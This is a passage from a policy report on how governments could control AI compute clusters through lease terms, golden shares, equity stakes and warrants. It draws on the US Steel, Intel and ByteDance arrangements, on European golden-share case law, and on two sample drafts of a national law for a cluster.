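| Security | Government-selected standards, including for "AI model weights" (the files of a trained model) | A plan that the bidder proposes and the department refines |
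| Model testing | An agreement with the US AI Safety Institute on "collaborative research and evaluations on AI models" | No such duty |
| Investors | Reports on sources of capital, and limits on people the government considers a risk | Majority American ownership, reviews and notice of changes |
| Small companies | A plan to offer spare computing to "startups and small firms on nondiscriminatory terms" | No such duty |
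| Government use | Access to models for national security, at market rates or better | Bidders may offer computing time |
| Chips | An appropriate share of advanced chips made in the US, or a plan to qualify them for use | Selection may favour domestic suppliers |

The model-testing duty came closest to addressing a dangerous training run. It applied to any model developed, run or stored at the site, and bidders also had to describe the frontier training they planned. But the order provided only for a memorandum of understanding about research and evaluation, and it gave the institute no power to stop a run.

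The order required only a plan for offering small companies capacity that the developer was not using for frontier training and had not allocated under another term. A developer that used the whole cluster for frontier training all year would have had nothing to offer them. This duty was weaker than the White House (2025) announcement suggested, which said that some capacity would be "committed for use by small businesses and startups".

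President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, after 190 days, with one sentence in Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The new order directs the Energy and Interior departments to offer suitable sites and contains none of the duties in the table. The Energy Department chose to keep strict rules on foreign investors, but a later official could just as easily drop them from the next tender.

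The change has most visibly affected power supply. The January order accepted gas plants as clean only if they captured at least 90% of their carbon dioxide. SB Energy now plans at least 9.2 gigawatts of gas generation for Portsmouth, and NextEra plans 2 gigawatts for Paducah. Savannah River would start with gas and move to nuclear power later.

The July order also gives agencies a reason to avoid control over projects they help finance. Financial support does not trigger a federal environmental review if the agency lacks "substantial project-specific control and responsibility" over how the recipient uses it. The order presumes no such control when the support covers less than half of a project's cost. An agency that attached detailed usage conditions to a loan might weaken that presumption and delay the project by triggering a review.

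### What a signed lease would have changed

No Energy Department data centre lease contained the January duties. The order set a deadline of 30 June 2025 for choosing developers, but the department did not issue its first request for proposals, for the Idaho site, until September. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025) describes this request as the first under President Trump.

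Suppose the department had signed a 20-year lease in June 2025 with the duty on model testing. The July order would not have removed that duty, because an executive order directs federal agencies but does not change their contracts. The department could have agreed with the tenant to delete the clause, or stopped enforcing it. But if the clause had stayed in the lease, a later administration could have enforced it again without the tenant's consent.

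The opposite case is more likely now. If the department signs leases in 2026 that don't require model testing, a later president who wants testing cannot impose it by instructing the department. Congress could pass a law that applies to all large clusters. Without such a law, the department would have to persuade the tenant to agree, perhaps by offering an extension or approving a sublease in return. The security terms proposed for Oak Ridge would also let the department act, but only if it could show that an untested model was a security risk to the project.

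Even a signed lease may not last if the government wants the tenant to leave. Since March 2026 the Interior Department has paid offshore wind developers billions of dollars to give up their federal leases, according to Latitude Media. State attorneys general and members of Congress argue that it lacked the authority to do so. If courts allow the payments, a later administration could try to buy out a data centre's lease in the same way, although this could be very expensive if the tenant had installed $70 billion of equipment.

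### Speed, competition and local consent

The department's main argument for the laboratory partnerships is speed. It told MeriTalk that the new model cuts the time to build a supercomputer from years to months. Processors age quickly, so a machine that takes three years to order and build may be outdated when it opens. Private money also reduces the public cost. At Portsmouth, SB Energy has promised to pay for $4.2 billion of power lines and for faster cleanup of the former uranium plant. The department expects cleanup at Paducah to cost about $17 billion and last until 2065, so a tenant that brings jobs and investment in the meantime is attractive.

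Opponents object that local people cannot easily refuse private companies' use of public sites. SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026) summarises a news report that officials want to use federal land partly to overcome growing local opposition to data centres. The two counties around Oak Ridge are introducing two-year bans on data centres, but the bans do not apply in the city, and local zoning rules do not bind federal property there. At Paducah, Kentucky's utility regulator must still approve the power agreement, so residents may have more influence over the electricity supply than over the use of the land.

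Another objection concerns contracts awarded without competition. The department sought competing offers for Paducah and Savannah River. But the Oak Ridge tender notes that federal purchasing rules do not apply, because the government is leasing out land, not buying anything, and the department reserves the right to grant the land in any lawful manner. Executive Order 14318 requires competition only for military land. The Portsmouth fact sheet mentions no competition and links part of the project to a trade agreement with Japan. Without rival offers, it is hard to judge whether SB Energy's contribution to the cleanup is a fair price for the site. The same would be true of the computing time at Lux if the department negotiated only with AMD and its partners.

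Speed is a weak reason to skip competition altogether. The January order gave bidders 30 days to respond, and Oak Ridge bidders had at most two months. Choosing among offers and negotiating takes longer. At Paducah, almost nine months passed between the request and the selection of Brookfield, which is still short for a project that will not be finished until 2031.

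## Government stakes in US Steel, Intel and ByteDance

The US government has a landlord's rights on federal land and a shareholder's rights in some companies, notably the steelmaker US Steel and the chipmaker Intel. At US Steel it can veto many decisions but has no claim on the profits. At Intel it acquired shares worth billions of dollars and promised to vote as the board recommends. The Chinese state owns only 1% of a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's creator, but appoints one of the subsidiary's directors. A government could copy any of these arrangements for a company that owns a compute cluster.

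| | US Steel | Intel | ByteDance subsidiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | June 2025 | August 2025 | April 2021 |
| Economic interest | None | About 10% agreed, part of it not yet released | 1% |
| Board seat | One director | None | One director |
| Vetoes | Ten kinds of decision | None | Reported, over content in China |
| What the state had to offer or withhold | Approval of a foreign takeover | Grants it had already promised | Licences and permission to operate |

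### The conditions of the US Steel takeover

The Japanese steelmaker Nippon Steel announced in December 2023 that it would buy US Steel. President Biden blocked the takeover in January 2025 under a law that lets the president stop foreign acquisitions that threaten national security. Trump had also opposed the deal, but in June 2025 he issued *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation*, which prohibits the takeover unless the companies sign a national security agreement and continue to comply with it. They signed the agreement, and completed the nearly $15 billion deal on 18 June.

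The agreement is confidential, but Nippon Steel has disclosed its main terms. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a Harvard Law Review article, summarises them. Nippon Steel must invest $11 billion in US Steel. US Steel must stay incorporated in the United States, maintain its production capacity there, and have US citizens on its board and in key management roles. The government receives a golden share, which has no economic value and no expiry date, and the right to appoint one director.

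US Steel's charter, the American equivalent of a company's articles, contains the vetoes. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* quotes the June 2025 version, under which the company needs written consent to:

- amend the charter, except as the security agreement allows;
- change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or move its legal home out of the United States;
- reduce, waive or delay the promised investments;
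- close, idle or sell the Granite City plant before 18 June 2027, or any other production site before 18 June 2035, except for a temporary idling or because of events beyond its control;
- depart from the government's recommendations on trade cases;
- make a significant acquisition of an American business that competes with US Steel or its suppliers;
- let its average spot price over six months fall below 85% of a published index;
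- accept direct financial help from the Japanese government, apart from commercial loans and support for research in Japan;
- cut employees' base salaries before 18 June 2030;
- make material changes to how it sources raw materials and steel in the United States.

The sourcing veto is weaker than it looks because it exempts changes intended to benefit the company, which include nearly all the changes managers make. The investment veto is stronger, but it does not provide funds if the company lacks them.

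The charter voids anything the company does without the required consent. Voiding a decision is a better remedy than damages when the decision is mainly a legal act, such as a sale or a merger. It helps less with physical events, because a court cannot undo the cooling of a furnace or the training of a model on a compute cluster.

US Steel's charter names Donald Trump and requires consent from him or someone he designates while he is president. At all other times, it requires consent from the Treasury and Commerce departments. The White House said the power belongs to whoever is president, but MarketBeat points out that the wording is specific to Trump. Under that wording, a later president would have to act through the two departments.

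US Steel has since adopted a new version of the charter, which Trump (2025) cites in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*. In the letter he delegates his consent powers to William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, and appoints David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, as the government's director. The companies had announced an "independent" director, according to S&P Global. Shapiro may be independent of US Steel, but he works for the government and remains a director only as long as he holds that job.

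### The dispute over Granite City

The government first relied on the golden share within three months of receiving it. The Japan Times (2025) reported that in September 2025 US Steel said it would use fewer slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, and concentrate slab production and processing at two other plants. Slabs are the thick pieces of steel that mills roll into sheet. The Granite City plant employed about 800 people. AIST's *Trump Uses 'Golden Share' to Halt U. S. Steel Granite City Shutdown* (2025) reports that work there would stop in November but that the company would keep paying the workers.

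Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told US Steel's chief executive, David Burritt, that the administration would not allow the company to stop supplying slabs to the plant. On 19 September the company reversed its decision and said it would supply them "indefinitely". The White House then said it had blocked the plan "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", according to Transport Topics.

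The Harvard Law Review article treats this as a veto. Burritt denied in January 2026 that Trump had vetoed the decision and said the company had restarted a blast furnace at the plant because demand had risen (CBS News' *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*). Both accounts can be accurate if the company dropped its plan before anyone formally refused consent.

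As a result, nobody tested whether the charter covered the plan. US Steel intended to maintain the plant and pay its workers, so it might have argued that this was a temporary idling, which needs no consent. But it had good reasons not to, since the takeover is lawful only while the companies comply with the security agreement, and US Steel benefits from Trump's steel tariffs, which Burritt called a "game changer". The threat probably worked as much because of these other powers as because of the wording of the golden share.

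No later formal use of the share has become public. When a reporter asked Lutnick in June 2026 whether the government had exercised it in its first year, he replied, "A little bit," but then indicated that the two sides had agreed on most things and that officials had not needed to use it (CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*). He described officials "just chatting" with the company when it considers cuts. Burritt had said in April that the share had not altered the company's strategy (Semafor's *US Steel CEO says Nippon deal is paying off* (2026)). Outsiders cannot check either statement, because there is no public record of plans that managers abandon after a phone call.

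The workers' union did not rely on the golden share. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump 'Golden Share' Deal* (2026) reports that the share does not prevent US Steel from moving jobs to non-union plants in the United States, one of the union's main fears about the takeover. In November 2026 the union reached a tentative contract that includes $4.5 billion of investment at its members' sites. WPXI's *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement with US Steel on new contract* (2026) reports that the union says this gives workers more security than the national security agreement alone. Granite City particularly needs such promises because its protection in the June 2025 charter ends in June 2027, eight years before that of the other plants.

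### A US Steel charter for a compute company

A compute company's charter could require government consent to close the cluster, sell it, move its processors abroad or delay the next generation of chips. US Steel's charter protects a named plant until 2035, which makes sense because steel plants run for decades. A cluster's processors age within a few years, so the compute company's charter should protect an amount of computing capacity rather than particular machines.

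The government would also need to learn of decisions in time to respond. Officials heard about Granite City because a company cannot shut down a plant without telling its workers, and this gave officials about two months to respond. Outsiders get no such warning of a training run, so a veto over dangerous runs would require advance notice of large ones and an official who could assess them within days. Giving the veto to one designated person, as at US Steel, allows a quick decision, but it also gives the company a strong incentive to stay on good terms with that person.

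### Grants exchanged for Intel shares

The Intel stake began as a subsidy. The Biden administration had awarded the company up to $7.865 billion under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that supports chip factories in the United States. According to Kasanmascheff's *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*, the company was to receive the money in stages as it finished construction or reached production targets. It could also earn up to $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the government.

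In August 2025 the Trump administration asked for shares in return. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US stock market regulator, the government would pay $8.87 billion in total and receive up to 433.3 million shares. At closing on 27 August, Intel received $5.7 billion and issued 274.6 million of the shares to the Commerce Department. The other 158.7 million went into escrow, an account from which Intel releases shares as the Secure Enclave payments arrive.

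Intel's board did not find the government's terms attractive, according to minutes that became public in a shareholder lawsuit. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department lawyer warned the company not to think of the talks as a negotiation. Richard Paisner, the shareholder who sued, accuses the board of giving in to "extortion". Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. A judge will hear the case on 10 December 2026.

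The government gave up much of its control over Intel's projects to get the shares. Under the original grant contract, Intel had to reach project milestones, follow workforce policies and share some of the cash from very successful projects. Intel reported that the Commerce Department removed all these duties except the workforce rules required by law. Some restrictions remain, including limits on expanding chip production in certain foreign countries and on spending the grants on dividends or share buybacks. Intel could still have to repay the money after a serious breach. The government's shares come with no board seat and no governance or information rights, so it now has fewer ways to influence Intel's factories than it had under the grant contract.

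### The promise to vote with the board

The Commerce Department must vote for the board's nominees and proposals, and against any that the board does not recommend. The agreement lets it vote freely only on proposals that would:

- breach the share agreement or the warrants;
- end or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the US government;
- seriously impair Intel's ability to meet its obligations under the agreement or the warrants.

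The government also never has to vote in a way that would break the law. The exception for damage to Intel's relationship with the government could be broad, since officials might apply it to many decisions they dislike. But it only lets the government vote its minority stake as it chooses, and only on matters that reach the shareholders.

The government's promise to vote with Intel's board mainly strengthens the directors. If the government casts 6% of the votes for the board's candidate in a contested election, an outside candidate needs slightly more than 53% of the remaining votes to win. Intel warned investors that the arrangement reduces the influence of other shareholders. Managers of a compute company might welcome a similar arrangement, but it would give the public little say over the cluster it helped fund.

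### How the warrants discourage a sale

The government also received warrants to buy up to 240.5 million more Intel shares at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for Intel and other companies, falls below 51%. The warrants expire in August 2030.

Intel's management may sell the foundry without asking the government. But if the share price is above $20, the government can then buy new shares at a discount. Assuming the sale itself does not change what the company is worth, this purchase would lower the value of every existing share.

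| Share price before the warrants are used | Government's gain | Loss per existing share |
|---|---|---|
| $20 or less | None | None |
| $25 | $1.1 billion | $0.23 |
| $55 | $8.0 billion | $1.61 |
| $140 | $27.5 billion | $5.51 |

For example, at $55 a share the company is worth $275 billion. The government pays $4.8 billion for its new shares, which raises the company's value to $279.8 billion, or $53.39 for each of its 5.24 billion shares. Existing shareholders lose almost 3% of the value of their shares to the government.

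The penalty is therefore largest when Intel is doing well. At the time of the deal, when the shares traded at about $25, a sale would have cost shareholders less than 1%. If the shares fell below $20, the warrants would not discourage a sale at all, although a struggling company has the strongest reason to sell a business that consumes so much capital. Even at $55, a buyer could overcome the penalty by offering a price that raised Intel's value by more than 3%.

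The warrants may also give the government bargaining power. A buyer of the foundry would want to know whether the government intended to exercise them, and officials could promise not to in exchange for commitments on jobs or production. This would be close to a veto, except that Intel could refuse the terms and accept the financial loss.

### The stake since 2025

Intel's share price has risen and fallen sharply. Counting all 433.3 million shares, the government's stake was worth about $61 billion at its peak on 22 June 2026 and about $24 billion on 6 November (Phillips 2026, *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*). Those figures include shares that the government does not yet have. Intel released about 24 million shares from escrow in the nine months to 26 September, so if it released none earlier, the government now holds about 299 million outright. At the 6 November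 price, those shares were worth around $16.5 billion, far more than the $5.7 billion the government had released at closing.

The government's share of Intel's votes is now smaller than the 9.9% stake Intel announced. In August 2026 Intel sold about 242 million new shares at $95 each, according to its *Form 8-K* (2026), which presumably diluted the government's stake. If Intel has roughly 5 billion shares, the government holds about 6% outright.

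Since late August 2026, the Commerce Department has been able to sell its released Intel shares, but only in offerings to a broad group of investors. It therefore cannot sell the whole block to one company that wants influence over Intel. If Intel never earns some of the Secure Enclave money, the government will receive half of the shares tied to that money without paying for them, and Intel will cancel the rest.

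### Warrants for access to a cluster

A public body could tie warrants to other promises a compute company makes. For instance, a university consortium might receive the right to buy cheap shares if its access fell below a fifth of the cluster's capacity, or if the operator leased more than half of the machines to a single customer. Managers could still make these decisions quickly, and lenders could calculate the cost in advance. The public body would need the right to audit the company to detect a breach.

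Warrants are a better remedy for gradual commercial changes than for dangerous uses. If a customer trained a model that could help people make weapons, cheap shares in the cluster would be poor compensation. The shares would also be worth little if the cluster belonged to a special purpose company that had borrowed most of its money and was close to insolvency. A contract could instead give the public body extra computing time if the operator breaks its promise. That time would be useful even if the shares were worthless.

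### China's 1% stakes

ByteDance's global parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands, but the Chinese state's stake is in a Beijing subsidiary, now called Beijing Douyin Information Service. The subsidiary holds licences for some of ByteDance's Chinese services, including Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. According to China's public company register, a company called WangTouZhongWen took 1% of the subsidiary in April 2021. Three state entities own WangTouZhongWen, including a fund backed by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. WangTouZhongWen appoints one of the subsidiary's three directors, and it gave the seat to Wu Shugang, an official.

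These records show who owns the stake and who sits on the board, but not how the director has voted or whether managers have changed a decision because of the director's presence. Press reports describe a charter that gives the director a say over strategy, senior appointments and content in China, but there is no public example of the director overruling management.

Weibo, a Chinese social media company listed in New York, has disclosed more about a similar stake. It told the US regulator in filings that a state-backed investor paid 10.7 million yuan, about $1.5 million, for 1% of its main Chinese operating company in 2020. The investor can appoint one of three directors and veto certain decisions on content and some future financing. Other Chinese companies may have accepted similar terms, but Weibo's disclosure is not evidence of what ByteDance agreed to.

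American supporters of a TikTok ban often cite the ByteDance stake as evidence that Beijing controls the app. The company answers, as Techdirt notes, that the stake concerns only the Chinese subsidiary. The register supports that answer as far as formal rights go, but Beijing can influence TikTok without shares. In 2020 the Chinese government added recommendation algorithms like TikTok's to its export control list, which gave it a say over any sale that included the algorithm. Washington can likewise influence the campus in Abu Dhabi without owning shares.

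A state that already has regulatory powers can still benefit from a 1% stake with a board seat, because its director receives the board papers before a decision, whereas a regulator usually learns of it afterwards. The stake also costs very little. For a compute company, following the Chinese model would mean placing the public director and any usage veto in the company that holds the operating licence and runs the scheduling software, even if a parent company elsewhere owns the processors. A veto over which jobs may run comes closer to controlling dangerous training than anything in the US Steel charter or the Intel agreement. But the same veto would let officials stop a newspaper or an opposition party from using the cluster, so a democratic government would need to limit it to defined risks and allow users to appeal to a court.

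### The state as both owner and regulator

All these arrangements face the objection that a state cannot neutrally regulate a company it partly owns. R Street, an American free-market think tank, argues that officials will put political aims before commercial judgement and that the company will seek protection instead of competing. It calls the proposed partial stakes in AI companies "golden shares", but its three historical examples are ordinary shareholdings, so they are better evidence about owning capital than about holding a narrow veto.

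The first example is Deutsche Telekom, in which the German government kept a large stake after the 1996 privatisation. R Street blames the stake for Germany's slow broadband, because the company lobbied for rules that protected its old copper network while Scandinavia moved ahead. But the Norwegian state owns more than half of Telenor, and the Swedish state is the largest shareholder in Telia, so state ownership alone cannot explain why Germany fell behind.

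Governments did interfere at Airbus. When production problems in 2006 delayed the A380 airliner by more than two years, the French president and the German chancellor negotiated over which country's plants would lose jobs. R Street acknowledges that the company still became a serious competitor to Boeing. Governments that jointly own a cluster could have similar arguments about where to build the next site or whose researchers should lose access during a shortage.

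Renault fits the objection best, because the French government had written a law that increased its own power as a shareholder. The new law gave double votes to long-term shareholders such as the state. In 2015 Renault's board proposed keeping one vote per share, and the government defeated the proposal by temporarily raising its stake from 15% to almost 20%, at a cost of about $1.3 billion. R Street calls the Granite City intervention nearly identical, but US Steel and its buyer had agreed to a list of vetoes beforehand, while Renault's other shareholders had not agreed to double votes for the state.

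The American stakes also create conflicts of interest. The Commerce Department owns the Intel shares, and its Bureau of Industry and Security decides whether Intel's competitors Nvidia and AMD may export their best chips. Refusing a licence to a competitor could raise the value of the department's own holding. This doesn't mean officials have favoured Intel, but a competitor that lost a licence would have reason to wonder whether they had. The Los Angeles Times commentary *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026) argues more broadly that a stake in one company disadvantages others that may have more promise.

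The government has no financial interest in US Steel's share price, so it cannot profit from favouring the company. But Kimmitt, who exercises the president's consent powers, also heads the agency that investigates unfairly priced imports, including steel. The June 2025 charter obliges US Steel to follow the government's recommendations in trade cases. Kimmitt could therefore influence which cases the company brings and how the government decides them.

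The Harvard Law Review article defends the golden share as a middle course between approving a risky takeover and blocking it. A company must agree to the terms, many of which have appeared in earlier security agreements. A veto is more flexible than a fixed prohibition because the company can try to persuade the government to allow a particular decision. Unlike Biden's ban, the golden share allowed a deal that US Steel and its shareholders wanted.

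The defence is persuasive for a short list of vetoes with clear limits, but less so for vetoes over prices and sourcing. A company's consent means less when the alternative is prohibition. Flexibility also gives companies a reason to please the officials they must persuade, even in unrelated matters. A published contract with fixed conditions could protect production capacity without giving anyone that influence. The article itself concludes that golden shares may only rarely be the right solution.

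Avoiding government shareholdings would not keep politics out of these companies either. Trump demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, on 7 August 2025, when the government owned no part of the company. In November 2026 Nvidia, in which the government has no stake, reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive after senior officials gave the board their views on national security. finanzen.at's *President Trump Wants the Government to Buy Nvidia Stock* (2026) reports that Trump suggested a week later that the government buy shares in Nvidia, though no talks had taken place. R Street's warning also responds to OpenAI's offer to give the government 5% of its shares, and to Senator Bernie Sanders' proposal that the government take 50% of the leading AI companies.

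A government that takes a stake in a compute company could reduce the conflict between its roles as shareholder and regulator by giving the shares to a body that does not decide the company's export licences, grid connections or safety rules. The EU's gigafactories will only partly separate these roles, because the European Commission will sit on each public governance body and also enforces the AI Act's rules for the general-purpose models that customers may train there.

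## European court rulings on golden shares

A European government that wanted a golden share like the one in US Steel might have to defend it in court. The EU treaties forbid national rules that restrict the movement of capital between member states, unless the government can justify them. The European Court of Justice has applied this prohibition to golden shares since the early 2000s and has rejected most of those it has examined.

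### From British privatisations to the Luxembourg court

The British government introduced golden shares in the 1980s so that it could sell state-owned companies, such as the engine maker Rolls-Royce, to private investors and still block a takeover by a foreign rival. Governments across Europe then used the same device in their own privatisations.

The EU treaties prohibit rules that dissuade people in one member state from investing in another, even if the rules treat everyone alike. A golden share can have this effect. Suppose a Danish pension fund needs a minister's approval to buy 15% of a French oil company, as a French fund would. The Danish fund has to pay lawyers and wait for an answer, and it may struggle to sell the stake later because the next buyer could need approval too.

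The European Commission published guidance on such rules in 1997 and later sued Belgium, France and Portugal. In 2001 the Advocate General, who advises the judges, recommended upholding all three countries' schemes, according to a European Court of Justice press release. But on 4 June 2002 the judges upheld only Belgium's. Portugal lost partly because its rules plainly discriminated against foreign investors by capping their shareholdings in some privatised companies. France's rules did not discriminate, so its case is more useful for understanding what a lawful veto requires.

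### Elf-Aquitaine and the Belgian gas network

The table compares the rules in two European Court of Justice rulings from 2002. *Commission v France* concerned the oil company Elf-Aquitaine, and *Commission v Belgium* concerned two companies that owned pipelines and gas storage.

| | France | Belgium |
|---|---|---|
| Main power | The minister had to approve any holding above 10%, 20% or a third of the capital or votes | The minister could object to the sale, pledging or change of use of strategic infrastructure |
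| Second power | The minister could oppose the sale or pledging of majority stakes in four subsidiaries | The minister could annul board decisions at the request of two non-voting government representatives |
| Time limit | The judgment mentions none | 21 days to object to a deal; 4 working days to request an annulment and 8 to decide on it |
| Criteria | The national interest | The national interest in energy, and the country's energy policy guidelines |
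| Duty to give reasons | The judgment mentions none | Yes |
| Court review | The judgment mentions none | Appeal to the Conseil d'État, Belgium's highest administrative court |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful |

France argued that in a crisis it could requisition Elf's oil reserves abroad only if the company's headquarters stayed in France. The Court accepted that a minimum supply of oil was a legitimate aim. But the decree did not limit the minister to refusals that protected the oil supply, and investors could not know in advance what would lead to a refusal. Before the lawsuit, France had offered to require approval only for purchases that might disrupt its fuel supplies, but the Commission considered the offer inadequate. France gave up the golden share in October 2002, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *France relinquishes state share in TotalFinaElf* (2002). The French company TotalFina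 had already taken over Elf by the end of 1999.

The Belgian companies did not need prior approval, but they had to notify the minister, who then had to act within the deadline. If the government's representatives attended a board meeting and objected to a decision, the company would know within twelve working days whether the decision stood. The Court also relied on Belgium's statement, which the Commission did not dispute, that ministers had to give formal reasons for their decisions and that courts could review those decisions.

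The Commission argued that a veto does not increase the supply of gas, and that long-term supply contracts or a licensing system would do more for energy security. The judges replied that such measures might not let the government react quickly enough, and that detailed rules for the whole industry could restrict companies more than an occasional veto.

A power to object afterwards can still be unlawful. France had such a power over the four subsidiaries, and the court rejected it because nothing limited the minister's discretion. Belgium's criteria were also somewhat vague, since "the national interest in the energy sector" leaves a minister considerable discretion. The court accepted them, probably because they applied to a short list of assets and decisions, whereas the French minister controlled who could own a large part of the company.

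### The conditions for a lawful veto

The two judgments apply the same test, which Bower summarises in a note on the rulings. A national veto that restricts investment is lawful only if:

- it serves a legitimate public interest, and a government that relies on public security can show "a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society";
- it does not discriminate against investors from other member states;
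- it helps to achieve its stated purpose;
- no less restrictive measure would achieve that purpose, so a government that demands prior approval must explain why a duty to notify would not be enough;
- its criteria are precise and objective, and investors can know them in advance;
- the people it affects can challenge a decision in court.

The Court counted deadlines and written reasons in Belgium's favour but did not make them separate conditions. In practice, a court can hardly review a refusal without reasons.

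Governments have tried to avoid the test by putting their vetoes into a company's articles instead of a law. Britain argued that its golden share in the airport company BAA was an ordinary instrument of company law, and lost in 2003. In *Commission of the European Communities v Kingdom of the Netherlands* (2006), the European Court of Justice considered special shares in the telecoms company KPN and the postal company TPG that required state approval for certain major management decisions. The Court treated these as state measures too, because the government had arranged them while privatising the companies. A public body is probably safer if it joins a private compute venture and negotiates reserved matters as any investor might, since its rights then come from a bargain with the other owners.

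### Volkswagen's blocking minority

A government can also change the ordinary voting rules for one company. A German law of 1960 did this for Volkswagen, in which the federal government and the state of Lower Saxony each held 20% when it was privatised. The European Court of Justice's *The Volkswagen Law restricts the free movement of capital* (2007), a press release on the judgment, describes three special rules:

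- no shareholder could cast more than 20% of the votes, however many shares it owned;
- major resolutions needed 80% of the shares represented at the meeting, instead of the usual 75%, so a holder of 20% could block them;
- the federal government and Lower Saxony could each appoint two members of the supervisory board for as long as they held any shares.

Together, the first two rules gave Lower Saxony more influence than its shareholding normally would have. An investor with half of Volkswagen's shares would have had no more votes than Lower Saxony and could not have overridden its veto. Germany argued that the law protected workers and small shareholders, but did not show why protecting them required giving public authorities a permanently stronger position. The Court ruled against all three provisions.

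Germany repealed the voting cap and the appointment rights but kept the 20% blocking minority. The Commission sued again and lost in October 2013. The Court held that its earlier ruling had condemned the blocking minority only in combination with the voting cap (Hamilton, 2013). *Agence Europe* quoted the Advocate General's view that the second case did not concern whether the blocking minority was lawful on its own, so that question remains open. A state that wants a blocking minority in a compute company would be safer buying enough shares to get one under the ordinary rules.

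### Later rulings on security

*Recent Golden Share Cases in the Jurisprudence of the Court of Justice*, a survey in the German Law Journal, found that the Court had consistently condemned special rights in privatised companies. A 2023 judgment shows how strictly the Court applies the requirement of a "fundamental interest of society". To protect local supplies of gravel, sand and clay, Hungary had blocked Xella, a Hungarian company with a chain of owners in Germany, Luxembourg and Bermuda, from buying a quarry. The European Court of Justice's *The objective of ensuring the supply of gravel, sand and clay* (2023) contrasts these materials with petroleum, telecommunications and energy, whose supply counts as a fundamental interest.

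The Court gave Xella the protection of an EU company even though its parent was in Bermuda. It also held that the EU's regulation on screening foreign investment did not cover the purchase, because the regulation applied only to investors from outside the EU. The EU replaced the regulation in June 2026, according to Feedbagel's *Foreign direct investment*. The Commission's original proposal would have extended screening to EU companies under foreign control.

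A pending case may clarify how much evidence a government needs. Estonia requires telecoms companies to get authorisation for network equipment, and the operator Elisa wanted to use Huawei's. In March 2026 Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta advised that states may exclude a manufacturer that poses a security risk, but that the measures must be proportionate (European Court of Justice's *Advocate General Ćapeta* (2026)). The law firm Jones Day reads the opinion as requiring a specific assessment of the risk, so general suspicion would not be enough (*EU Court to Clarify EU Boundaries on National Security Measures*). The opinion does not bind the judges. In July a Bucharest court suspended Huawei's similar case against Romania until the European Court of Justice rules (Moise's *Procesul Huawei împotriva statului român a fost suspendat* (2026)).

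### Two drafts of a law for a compute cluster

Suppose a member state wants its minister to have a veto over sales and foreign customers of a privately owned cluster. The cluster serves hospitals and the electricity grid as well as AI developers. A first draft might read:

> No one may acquire more than 10% of the company, and the company may not serve a foreign customer, without the minister's prior approval. The minister may refuse approval in the national interest.

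This draft would probably fail. It repeats the main faults of the Elf decree, and it singles out foreign customers, including those from other member states. The treaties protect trade in services within the EU as well as investment, so even a Danish company that wanted to rent a few processors for a short time could challenge it.

A second draft has a better chance:

1. The company must notify the minister 21 days before anyone takes control of it, before it moves processors abroad, and before it gives one customer more than a quarter of its capacity.
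2. The minister may object within those 21 days. If the minister does not respond, the deal may proceed.
3. The minister may object only if the deal would seriously threaten computing services for hospitals or the grid, or help someone build weapons of mass destruction.
4. Published guidance lists the evidence that counts, such as past breaches of sanctions or a plan to end the hospitals' service.
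5. If binding conditions would remove the threat, the minister must impose them instead of objecting.
6. The same rules apply to domestic and foreign buyers and customers.
7. The minister must give written reasons, and a court can suspend or annul the decision.

| Proposed deal | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| A pension fund from another member state buys 15% | The minister can refuse, but would probably lose in court | Needs no notice |
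| A buyer of the whole company plans to end the hospitals' service | The minister can refuse, but the law itself may fall | The minister can require the service to continue, or object |
| The Irish subsidiary of an American cloud company rents 60% of the capacity | The minister can refuse, but would probably lose in court | The minister needs evidence of a threat beyond the company's nationality |
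| A domestic customer uses 20% of the capacity to train a model that could help make biological weapons | The minister has no power | The minister receives no notice |

Under the second draft, the deal must wait 21 days, which is stricter than Belgium's rules. Belgium told the Court that its notices did not suspend a deal. The state could justify the wait by arguing that it cannot retrieve a model once a customer has copied it elsewhere.

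The last row of the table shows that a narrow law misses some dangerous training runs. A lower threshold would catch more of them, but it would also burden more harmless customers and make the law harder to defend.

It is also uncertain whether judges would regard computing as a fundamental interest of society. The argument is strong for machines that keep hospitals and the power grid running, but much weaker when the aim is simply to have a national AI industry, because the Court does not accept purely economic aims as a justification.

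### Vetoes created by EU legislation

The 2002 test applies to national rules, but the three approval powers over the EU's gigafactories come from an EU regulation. The same provision in a national law might well fail the test, because it requires prior approval on loosely worded grounds and sets no deadline.

An EU regulation is in a stronger legal position than a national measure. A single government that restricts investment may be favouring its own companies over those of other member states, which the free movement rules exist to prevent. The EU's legislature acts for all member states, and the Court usually overturns its policy choices only if they are manifestly inappropriate. A consortium that wanted to remove the veto altogether would have to persuade the EU's courts that the regulation was invalid.

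The consortium would have a better chance of challenging an individual refusal, because the governance body still has to act proportionately and give reasons. If a national government added its own veto over a gigafactory on its territory, that veto would also have to meet the full test for national rules.

### The French state and Bull

France still uses special shares. In November 2024 it received one in Bull, a supercomputer maker then owned by the heavily indebted technology group Atos. Bull's products include supercomputers for France's nuclear deterrent, according to The Brussels Times' *French Government completes buyout of Atos’ strategic operations*. In a unanimous report earlier that year, *Atos : une intervention tardive et insuffisante de l’État* (Sénat, 2024), two French Senate committees criticised the government for acting too late and doing too little about Atos.

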